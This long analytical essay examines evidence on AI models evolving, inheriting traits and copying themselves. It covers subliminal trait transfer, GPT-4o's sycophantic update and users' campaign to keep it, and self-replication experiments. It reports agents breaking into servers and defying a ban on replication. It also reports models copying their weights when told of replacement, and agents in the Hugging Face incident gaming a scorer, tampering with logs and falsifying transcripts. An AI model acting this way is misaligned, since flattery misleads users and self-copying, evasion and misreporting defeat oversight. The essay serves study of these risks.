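Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This can pass on traits that the developer didn't choose or notice. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to EFE's news report on their study, *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, they gave GPT-4.1 a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of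 the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

The researchers also tried teacher models with harmful tendencies. The student models went on to encourage crime and violence, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The theoretical explanation is that if teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any subject pushes the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved. This happens even though nobody designed the numbers as a code. Part of the signal can be how often each number appears. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this by replacing the numbers in a teacher's lists with random ones while preserving each number's frequency. This kept 40–92% of the effect in one family of small models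 but only 5–36% in another, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student came from the same model. Tang and colleagues detected it between unrelated models too, but it was usually tiny. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group with unbiased teachers.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat the whole comparison group | Median rise in preference among those students |
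|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 percentage points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 percentage points |

The effect also depends on how the student is trained and tested. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students by adding a small set of weights, called an adapter, to a frozen model. The preference passed to the student only when the adapter was the right size, and it did not pass when they retrained the whole model. One student chose wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the standing instructions used in training. Without them it chose wolves in 13%, close to the 9% it started from. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fragile by-product of the method. That seems too strong, since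 Tang and colleagues produced the effect by retraining all of a small model's weights.

More complicated traits are harder to pass on. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the teacher failed to transmit the view that AI is superior to humans when that view came only from a prompt. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a tendency to hack in an agent's environment was transmitted, but the result depended on the exact set-up. Inheritance may also be inexact. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students sometimes picked up a related trait more strongly than the one their teacher had.

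Subliminal learning is a form of heredity, not selection. It makes an unwanted trait common only if teacher models with the trait get more students than those without it. But it makes breeding models for chosen traits harder, because a developer who picks a teacher for its skill at mathematics and reads every line of its output may still pass on an unwanted trait. The risk looks greatest where a company trains each version of a model on the output of a closely related one.

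### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they wanted to hear. It praised people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

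OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. Training makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer that are rated highly. This update added ratings based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main rating signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

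User approval therefore influenced both the model's answers and OpenAI's decision on whether to release it. This can favour flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users are mistaken on 20 questions out of 100, and that they give a thumbs-up to 80% of answers that agree with them and 50% of answers that contradict them. An honest model agrees 80 times and contradicts 20 times, which earns it 64 + 10 = 74 thumbs-up. A model that always agrees earns 80, despite being wrong 20 times. The honest model would earn more only if users approved of more than 80% of its corrections.

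Harris assumed evaluators who reward deception and found that it then spreads. In this case, some real evaluators apparently did reward something close to deception, though the model need not have meant to mislead anyone. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and does not isolate how much the thumbs-up data contributed. In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

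### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours thousands of people were protesting, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from that period. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of why the campaigners cared than of how many users agreed with them.

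The reprieve lasted about six months. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). That figure probably understates how many people liked it, since users had to pick it over a newer default. Some business customers could use it in customised assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 641 days between the model's release and its February retirement, including 451 before GPT-5 replaced it as the default. Most of the other 190 days were the result of users' protests.

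Software developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, gives 23 October as the end date for the earliest version. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a technology blog post, says GPT-4o will leave the interface altogether on 14 January 2027.

### Being defended without wanting to survive

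A model whose users object to its removal stays in service longer than an equally capable one whose users don't, like the entrenched systems in Hendrycks's argument, so whatever makes people attached to it raises its fitness. This can happen without the model knowing about or mentioning a possible shutdown. The self-spreading personas on Reddit produced pleas for survival that readers could repost, but with GPT-4o, ordinary warm conversation was enough to make people act to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its withdrawal, which would make their attachment a safety problem in itself.

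Longer service counts as fitness only if it leads to more successors, and there is better evidence that later models inherited the trait than that they descended from GPT-4o itself. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2", which gained a more appealing personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It didn't say that either model descended from GPT-4o's weights. The designers may just have imitated what people missed, which counts as inheritance under Hendrycks's broad definition. Warmth and flattery are also different traits, and a developer could in principle keep one while removing the other.

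Some people at OpenAI were selecting against GPT-4o. Wu quotes a member of its technical staff who called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it "dies soon". OpenAI also listed lower emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. The company prevailed because only it had the weights. According to 量子位, one campaigner proposed in October 2026 that OpenAI publish them, which would end its exclusive control.

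### How far the domestication claim holds

In all these records, people made the decisions, as they do in domestication. Uploaders chose which open models to build on, and OpenAI chose when to release, restore and retire GPT-4o. None of the models arranged its own copying. People also select for helpfulness. OpenAI rewards answers for being correct, useful and safe, and says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Most ChatGPT users had moved to a newer model before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which suggests that attachment to a model doesn't always determine which one people use.

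Boudry and Friederich's argument requires more than human control, however, because developers can weed out only the deceit they notice. The April update gives some support to both sides, since users' approval helped a sycophantic model get released, but OpenAI removed it within days. That change was drastic enough for people to notice over a weekend, and they might miss a slower drift towards flattery.

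GPT-4o is one product from one company, and the update is well known because it failed, so these cases can't show how often selecting for approval favours pleasing answers over true ones. After that update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when tests with users look good. If it keeps to that, a model that people like but experts distrust should be less likely to be released.

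## Whether current models can copy themselves

People made every decision about GPT-4o, from its release to its retirement. They would have less control over a model that could set up working copies of itself on other machines. To do this, an agent has to gain control of a machine, move its weights and harness there, and start the model. The copy then has to do the same for the line to continue. Several groups have tested parts of this task since 2024. In most of these tests, researchers told the agent to copy itself, so the results are evidence of what models can do but don't show whether a model would try unasked.

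### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, were the first to claim that AI models had copied themselves. They built agents on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, and gave them access to the place where the copy would run. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that in ten trials the Llama agent made a separate, working copy 50% of the time and the Qwen agent 90%. With only ten trials, the Llama agent's true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

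To copy themselves, the agents explored the computer to find out what they consisted of, made a plan and dealt with problems such as missing files and conflicting programs, sometimes by restarting the machine. In one scenario, the researchers set the agent up to notice a coming shutdown and copy itself first. In another, they told it to make a copy that would make further copies. Pan and colleagues warn that this could end in an uncontrolled population that forms "an AI species". Their experiments show that the agents could carry out such instructions, which falls far short of showing that a population of them could grow against opposition.

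The group's next paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), claims to be the first to test the task end to end, but the claim holds only for the part that begins once the agent has access to the target. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report a 70% success rate on that part for an agent that used a simple harness and a Qwen model with only 32 billion weights. These models had evidently learned enough about the software that runs them to set it up. Neither the model's size nor the difficulty of installing it seems to be much of a barrier when somebody else provides the machine.

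### Testing the skills separately

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of tests called RepliBench. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of the developer's control, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it there for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks and tested five leading models on them. They concluded that none was a credible threat yet, although the models succeeded at many components of replication and were improving rapidly.

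Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring above 50% in 15 of the 20 families of tasks. This measure was generous, because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts has about an even chance of passing.

A model can also score well on separate skills and still fail at the whole task. With a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would get through all four only 13% of the time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an agent found a weakness about 80% of the time, used it to get in about 53% of the time, and then copied itself in 88% of cases. Together, these rates give an overall success rate of about 37%, even with ready-made tools for the copying step.

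The institute has continued to measure the capability. According to Air and colleagues, its figure rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Later tests are of interest partly because they can show whether a similar rise occurs when one agent has to do everything in a single run.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published such a test in May 2026. An agent ran in one isolated environment on a server, and its target, a web application with one weakness the researchers had planted, ran in a second. In a single prompt, the researchers told the agent to get control of the target and install a working model on it, together with the harness and the prompt. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

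| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, without refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
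| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The success rate for Claude Opus rose from 6% to 81% between May 2025 and February 2026, and the rate for GPT-5 and its successors rose from 0% to 33% between August 2025 and March 2026. Open-weight models also improved quickly. Qwen3.6-35B (the "35B" means 35 billion weights) succeeded in 13% of runs, up from 0% for its predecessor of the same size. The smallest model in the table had the highest success rate of the open-weight models.

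Claude and GPT are closed models that run on their developers' hardware, so they had no weights of their own to copy in this test, and the researchers gave them Qwen's. In all 29 of its successful runs, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a copy of another company's model, not of itself. If that copy had attacked a new target, it would have had only Qwen's ability. Palisade uses these results to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they are as capable as Claude. This seems reasonable, though harnesses and refusals differ between models.

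All three Claude versions took full control of the target in at least 97% of the runs they didn't refuse, so breaking in was not what held them back. Claude Opus 4 then copied the weights to the target in 8 of its 36 runs and finished with 2 working copies, while Claude Opus 4.6 copied them in 35 of 36 and finished with 29. Nearly all the improvement between those two versions was in moving and starting a large model, which is ordinary systems administration. Developers train models for this work because customers want it, so this part of the capability will probably keep improving even if nobody works on replication.

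Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse but made a working copy in only 19%. It passed the copying to a second agent, and most of the runs that failed after taking control failed around that step. Once the second agent had started, runs typically failed because the model ran out of context or the transfer took too long. Better harnesses could fix both problems, and the researchers hadn't tuned theirs for any open-weight model, so their rates may understate what these models could already do against equally easy targets.

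### Copies of copies

The researchers next tested whether a copy could make a copy. They saved the state of a target on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself and started new runs from there against a second target. They then did the same for a third step. The success rate fell from 19% to 9%, then 6%.

The lineage does not appear to have been losing its abilities. The copies had the same weights as the original and took control of their targets more often, in 94% and 96% of runs compared with 64%. They lost more runs while moving the weights and getting the model to respond. Each step in the lineage also had different targets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being a copy from that of the target. The difference between 9% and 6% is small enough to be chance.

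For a more realistic trial, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with one prompt and left it alone. It took over the second machine, installed its weights and harness, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. Every target had a different weakness, and the prompt contained no information about the later ones. The three replications took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, with the last copy working.

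The researchers had set up each machine to point to the next, so the agents did not have to search for targets. A single chain is also too few to estimate how often chains would succeed. If each step succeeded 33% of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did against the first target, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries.

The chain averaged about 54 minutes per copy. A rare variant with a 5% advantage needs 200 generations to take over, which would take about seven and a half days at that pace. But the chain had hardly any variation for selection to act on, since every copy received the same weights and the same prompt. Across the experiments, the agents chose different startup scripts, settings and ways of transferring the files. The experiments didn't test whether such differences are inherited, that is, whether a copy with an unusual setup would give its own successors the same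 setup.

### What it would take to grow

For these agents, R is the number of attempts each copy makes multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. To keep R above 1, each copy has to make more than 3 attempts if 33% of attempts succeed, and more than 16 if 6% do. These figures assume that nobody removes a copy before it has made all its attempts. Even if R is slightly above 1, a line that starts from one copy is likely to die out by chance.

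Refusals greatly affect this calculation. In the third step of Palisade's chain, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 327 of 421 runs. If refusals count as failed attempts, it succeeded 1.4% of the time and would need more than 70 attempts per copy. But refusals are weak protection, because rewording the request got around many of them and anyone can train an open-weight model to stop refusing.

The runs most relevant to R are probably those in which the agent that made the copy also launched it against the next target, without help from the researchers' software. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 2 of 32 runs. With so few successes, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, so one success could take between 5 and nearly 60 attempts on average.

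A copy also has to find machines it can use. Palisade cites 10 days as the median time companies take to detect an intrusion. Suppose a copy survives that long and each attempt takes an hour. If it always has a new target, it can make 240 attempts, and R is about 14 even with a 6% success rate. If it finds a suitable machine only once every five days, it makes two attempts, and R is about 0.67 even with a 33% success rate. How often copies find suitable machines therefore matters more than the difference between the best and worst success rates above, and nobody has measured it. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is likely to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

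### Weak targets, large files and scarce hardware

Critics of the Palisade study mostly object to its test conditions. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compares such environments to "soft jelly". He thinks the results might look far less alarming in a real company with even a medium level of monitoring. The researchers concede much of this. Each target had one easy weakness and none of the defensive layers that real systems have.

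In the calculation of R, a copy with a one-in-three chance of success can make up for failures by trying again. Retrying can help if a transfer timed out, but not if the machine has no weakness the model can find. A test in which every target is vulnerable can't show how common each kind of failure would be.

A cybersecurity expert named Watkins says in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. He thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate at present because of the resources it needs. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would take about 16 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

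Air and colleagues reply that large transfers and busy processors are normal wherever people work with AI. They have a point, since the organisations with suitable hardware are often the ones where such traffic looks ordinary. But the hardware is expensive, and somebody may notice when a machine they need is busy with something else. In some runs the agents avoided transferring weights between machines by downloading the public Qwen weights from Hugging Face. A lineage of copies that relied on such downloads would depend on Hugging Face, which could block them.

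Hardware limits large models more than small ones. Qwen3.5-122B needs two specialised data-centre processors, which few internet-reachable servers have. Qwen3.6-27B did better with a single older one, and it is close to a size that expensive home computers can handle. Scarce hardware will therefore become a weaker defence if small models keep improving, a possibility that Anthropic examined next.

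### Small models on household devices

On 12 October 2026, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic published a study of replication on cheap consumer devices. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) describes the part that used real hardware. The researchers bought fifteen unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a Google model with 26 billion weights among them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. The test showed that such boxes can run a model together, but nothing in it replicated.

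The researchers tested spreading on eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. The devices required no login, and the researchers call the result an upper bound on real-world success. According to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), they left out the break-in because earlier work had shown that small models can manage that step, and they wanted to know whether a model could get AI software running on a device it had never seen.

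Like Claude in the Palisade study, GLM-5.2 copied a different model, not itself. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), an openly hostile commentary, points out that GLM-5.2 is far too big for a TV box. It ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device. Turning off that server would have stopped the spread.

The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models small enough for such hardware, with fewer than 30 billion weights, completed individual steps of self-replication but struggled to carry out the whole process. They did best at setup, where a Qwen model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware tested.

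That Qwen model's success rate at setup also rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% once each generation could read notes from the one before, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* compares this to Lamarck's idea of evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired. The comparison is fair with respect to heredity, but the gain could come entirely from changes between parent and offspring (the transmission term of the Price equation), with no selection among the notes.

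Evolution on such devices would also be slow. Centrum.cz reports that setup alone took the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150. At the smaller model's pace, two hundred generations would take eight to fourteen months, compared with about a week for Palisade's chain on rented servers.

To illustrate scale, Anthropic took the example of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under one controller) that infected more than 2 million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. A botnet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, or one for every fifteen devices, and its combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 high-end data-centre processors. To make one successor, a copy would have to hijack another fifteen devices, and all of them would have to stay on. If each device were available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all fifteen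 would be available together only 46% of the time. Spare devices would help, but each copy would then need more than fifteen.

When an internet provider quarantined customers whose devices were infected with the Mirai botnet's software, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no notice. If infections disappear at a steady rate, these figures imply an average lifetime of about 5.5 days with quarantine and 10.4 days without it. Software that infects one new device every seven days would then have an R of about 0.8 with quarantine and 1.5 without it. Quarantine can push R below 1 more easily for a slow replicator than for a fast one, although Anthropic's researchers expect AI botnets to adapt to countermeasures.

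Anthropic forecasts that small models will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small models that spread their own weights may be possible soon after. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that a swarm of them was 6 to 12 months away. The forecast is more credible than most because it extends a trend by only a few months. But GLM-5.2's level here means success against simulated devices with no login. A small model could reach that level on schedule and still fail against real devices whose owners or makers had fixed the obvious security flaws. According to Centrum.cz, Anthropic accepts that it hasn't shown a replicator spreading by itself among real consumer devices.

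### Paying for computing

A population of agents could rent machines instead of taking them over. In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described "rogue replication" as a threat in its own right, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. The Anthropic researchers quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mention a model that "scams people for compute credits" as one form rogue replication might take.

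Palisade's figures give an idea of how much such agents would have to earn. The processor that ran Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so one copy costs $24 to $48 a day. The two processors that ran Qwen3.5-122B rent for $5 to $8 an hour together, or $120 to $192 a day. In this version, R depends on how much money the copies earn instead of on break-ins. If each copy costs $36 a day and earns $60, the population can pay for about 1.7 times as many copies the next day, but if each earns only $30, the population has to shrink.

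Earnings would probably fall as copies multiplied, because the copies would compete for the same customers or victims, and banks and cloud companies would learn to recognise them. Running ten thousand copies at $36 a day each would cost $360,000 a day. If the copies run on rented computers, a cloud company can also close an account and stop every copy that depends on it, which defenders cannot do against a worm.

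### Replication in the developers' safety rules

Leading developers publish frameworks that list the model abilities that should trigger extra safeguards. Two of these frameworks now give replication less weight, though models have become better at it. Air and colleagues trace the changes to both. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require the safeguards it calls ASL-3. In 2024 the company made it a "checkpoint", which doesn't by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version drops it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

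A closed model can't copy itself without first obtaining its weights, so the security around those weights may matter more than the model's skill at installing software. That skill matters much more for an open-weight model, and testing for it is useful only before release, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. But in Palisade's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen on 29 machines without access to its own weights. A closed model with that ability could start a lineage of an open model, and securing the closed model's weights would not prevent this.

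## Whether models try to copy themselves unasked

The agents in Palisade's tests copied models because a prompt told them to. Air and colleagues therefore measured whether agents could replicate (capability), not whether they would seek to (propensity). An agent that copied itself unasked would need another reason, which could come from its training or the task it was doing, for example.

### Jobs that extra copies make easier

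Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave agents ordinary jobs in which running more copies of themselves would help. They tested 21 model variants, counting the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two variants. Each agent ran as an online service under Kubernetes, a widely used program that starts, stops and counts copies of software on a group of machines.

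In one job, requests piled up until the service responded too slowly, and the agent had to get it working properly again. In the other, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept shutting down its instances. The instructions did not mention copying. Every variant tried each job ten times.

The researchers worked out how many instances each job required. The overloaded service needed three, including the original, so they counted any more as excess. For the shrinking service, they looked mainly for unnecessary groups of instances.

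| | Overloaded service | Shrinking service |
|---|---|---|
| Variants that copied themselves at least once | 18 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Trials with at least one copy | 157 of 210 | 131 of 210 |
| Variants that made excess copies at least once | 14 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Trials with excess copies | 71 of 210 | 67 of 210 |

The results are too weak to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that more than half of the agents have a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication, because copying was the intended solution to both jobs. An agent solved the first job only if it reached at least three instances, and the second only if it set up a new, separate group of instances. Copying was also easy, because Kubernetes handled most of the steps. When an agent ran on a closed model, only its software and settings were copied, and the copy kept using the developer's hosted model.

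The excess copies are more interesting, but nobody had told the agents that three instances were enough. OpenAI's o4-mini typically went straight to three instances, then to five if the service was still slow, as a cautious human administrator might. Qwen2.5-72B made an average of 6.6 new copies per trial when two would have been enough. GPT-4o exceeded the limit in only one trial of ten, but judging by the totals, it made at least 20 new copies in that trial.

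Some of the excess came from mistakes. One agent, running on Qwen3-8B, made extra copies of an unrelated service that the researchers had planted as a distraction, which did nothing to spread the agent itself. Another, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, set up a new group of instances, then saw that the old group was still shrinking and set up a second new group.

A drive to make copies should also appear in both jobs. Qwen2.5-72B made excess copies in all ten trials with the overloaded service and in none with the shrinking one. Claude Sonnet 4 made them in no trials of the first job and nine of the second. Across the 21 variants, the two rates are almost uncorrelated (about −0.14, where 0 means no relation). The different ways of counting excess may explain part of this, but the pattern looks more like agents responding to particular situations than a stable drive to make copies.

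Two reports from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Zhang and colleagues work, contain the same data, so they don't independently confirm these results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers the overloaded service. It places agents in a "yellow zone" for self-replication, in which developers should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. It also finds that larger models within a family copy themselves more often. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of trials with a copy rose from 0% for the smallest model to 40% for the middle one and 100% for the largest. The report treats this as rising risk, but it could equally be rising competence, since agents had to add instances to do the job.

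In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that agents completed the shrinking-service job in only 25 of 210 trials. Many kept adding instances to the group that the automatic process was shutting down. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most excess copies, averaging nine per trial, but completed the job in only two of ten trials. Liu and colleagues consider it especially dangerous for an agent to be both aggressive and ineffective. Such an agent could certainly waste a lot of computing power, but it is not good at surviving if it keeps adding copies where they will soon be shut down.

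The 2026 report tests newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for other risks, but its self-replication results come from the same 21 variants. Those variants are all based on models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what current models would do.

### A ban and a threat of shutdown

Zhang and colleagues also gave four models the overloaded service and added a rule against consuming or interfering with any of the cluster's resources. In another version, they kept the rule and warned the agent that it would be shut down and replaced by another agent if it failed.

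| Model | Trials with a copy, no rule | With the ban | With the ban and the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The paper says the Claude models complied perfectly with the ban on replication, but its results show this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in every trial despite the ban, though it never made more copies than the job needed. The rule conflicted with the job, since adding instances uses the cluster's resources, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B nearly always put the job first. This seems more worrying than the excess copies, because here the agents did something their instructions prohibited.

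The threat of shutdown made almost no difference. The four models copied themselves in 21 of 40 trials with the ban alone and in 22 of 40 with the threat added. Zhang and colleagues describe o4-mini's rise from two trials of ten to three as part of a concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but one extra trial could easily be chance. An experiment would need about 290 trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 20% to 30%.

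The paper's finding that reasoning makes agents more restrained has a similar weakness. With the overloaded service, Qwen3-8B made excess copies in five trials with reasoning and seven without, while Qwen3-32B did so in eight with reasoning and ten without. For the shrinking service, the paper gives Qwen3-32B's results as four with reasoning and seven without in one place, but swaps the two numbers in another.

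### Three explanations for unprompted copying

Agents have also tried to copy themselves when copying wasn't an ordinary part of the job. In 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told they would be replaced. Apollo had given the models a goal the replacement would not share. Developers have since released several newer generations to replace those models, so the finding is better evidence that models can behave this way than of how often they do now.

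At least three explanations could account for this behaviour, and more than one may apply to the same case. The simplest is that the job called for it, as with the overloaded service. Another is that the model reasoned that it had to keep running to finish its job, as Omohundro predicted capable planners would. The third is that the model was continuing a familiar story, since its training text contains many stories about AI systems that escape, and a test that mentions a shutdown and a second server may resemble the start of one. Wording can matter a great deal, since one added sentence cut GPT-4o's attack rate in the Sugarscape trials.

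Researchers could tell these explanations apart by changing one feature of a test at a time. The table lists what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

| Change to the test | The job called for copies | The model must keep running to finish | The model is continuing a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra copies no longer help with the job | Copying stops | Copying continues if shutdown still threatens the job | Copying continues |
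| Another agent will finish the job just as well | Copying continues | Copying stops | Copying continues |
| The same threat appears in dull administrative language | Copying continues | Copying continues | Copying stops or becomes rarer |

If researchers made all three changes at once, none of the explanations would predict much copying. Any copying that remained would suggest a lasting drive, perhaps acquired in training.

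The shrinking service can't separate these explanations, because the agent's job was to keep its own service running. An agent that cared only about the job would have made copies, and so would one that cared only about its survival. The threat of shutdown is slightly more informative. It gave agents another reason to keep running and made the instructions sound more like a story about a rogue AI, yet copying hardly changed. However, two of the four models were already copying themselves in nearly every trial, so only o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much room to change. Claude Sonnet 4 made exactly the two copies the job needed in every trial, with and without the ban, which fits the first explanation best.

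None of the three explanations involves selection for copying. In these tests, every trial of a given model began with the same weights and instructions, and the number of copies an agent made had no effect on which agents the researchers ran next. Customers' preference for persistent agents might have contributed indirectly, but that would be selection for persistence, with copying as a side effect.

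### The attack on Hugging Face

Unplanned incidents can show what agents do when researchers haven't designed the situation around copying. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July attack in which agents running on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating it.

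About 1,200 agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, each in its own isolated environment, but they communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked across the whole test, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and METR concluded that they did so to understand how the scoring program worked.

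This motive fits the first explanation better than a drive to survive or spread. A reader of one investigator's essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested much the same thing, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. The agents did not all behave alike. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong, quotes one agent that judged another's activity malicious and declined to take part.

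Conclusions about motive depend partly on what agents wrote while they worked, but noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified. An agent's written reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but it isn't enough to establish which explanation is right. Changing the conditions and watching what the agent does, as in the table above, is a better test.

Breaking out of an isolated environment is also different from replicating. The 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, which could have spread a cheat from one agent to another without any agent copying itself. To show that an agent had replicated, investigators would have to find one running on a machine where nobody had started it. Showing that such copies formed a self-sustaining population would also require evidence that they were replacing themselves at least as fast as people removed them.

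In another incident from 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found and used real security flaws and escaped its test environment. Air and colleagues say the incident did not involve transferring weights or replicating. Amodei's forecast that a swarm of small self-spreading models was still months away suggests that he knew of no self-sustaining population. This is only indirect evidence, since a small population could go unnoticed for some time.

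### How stray copies could start undirected selection

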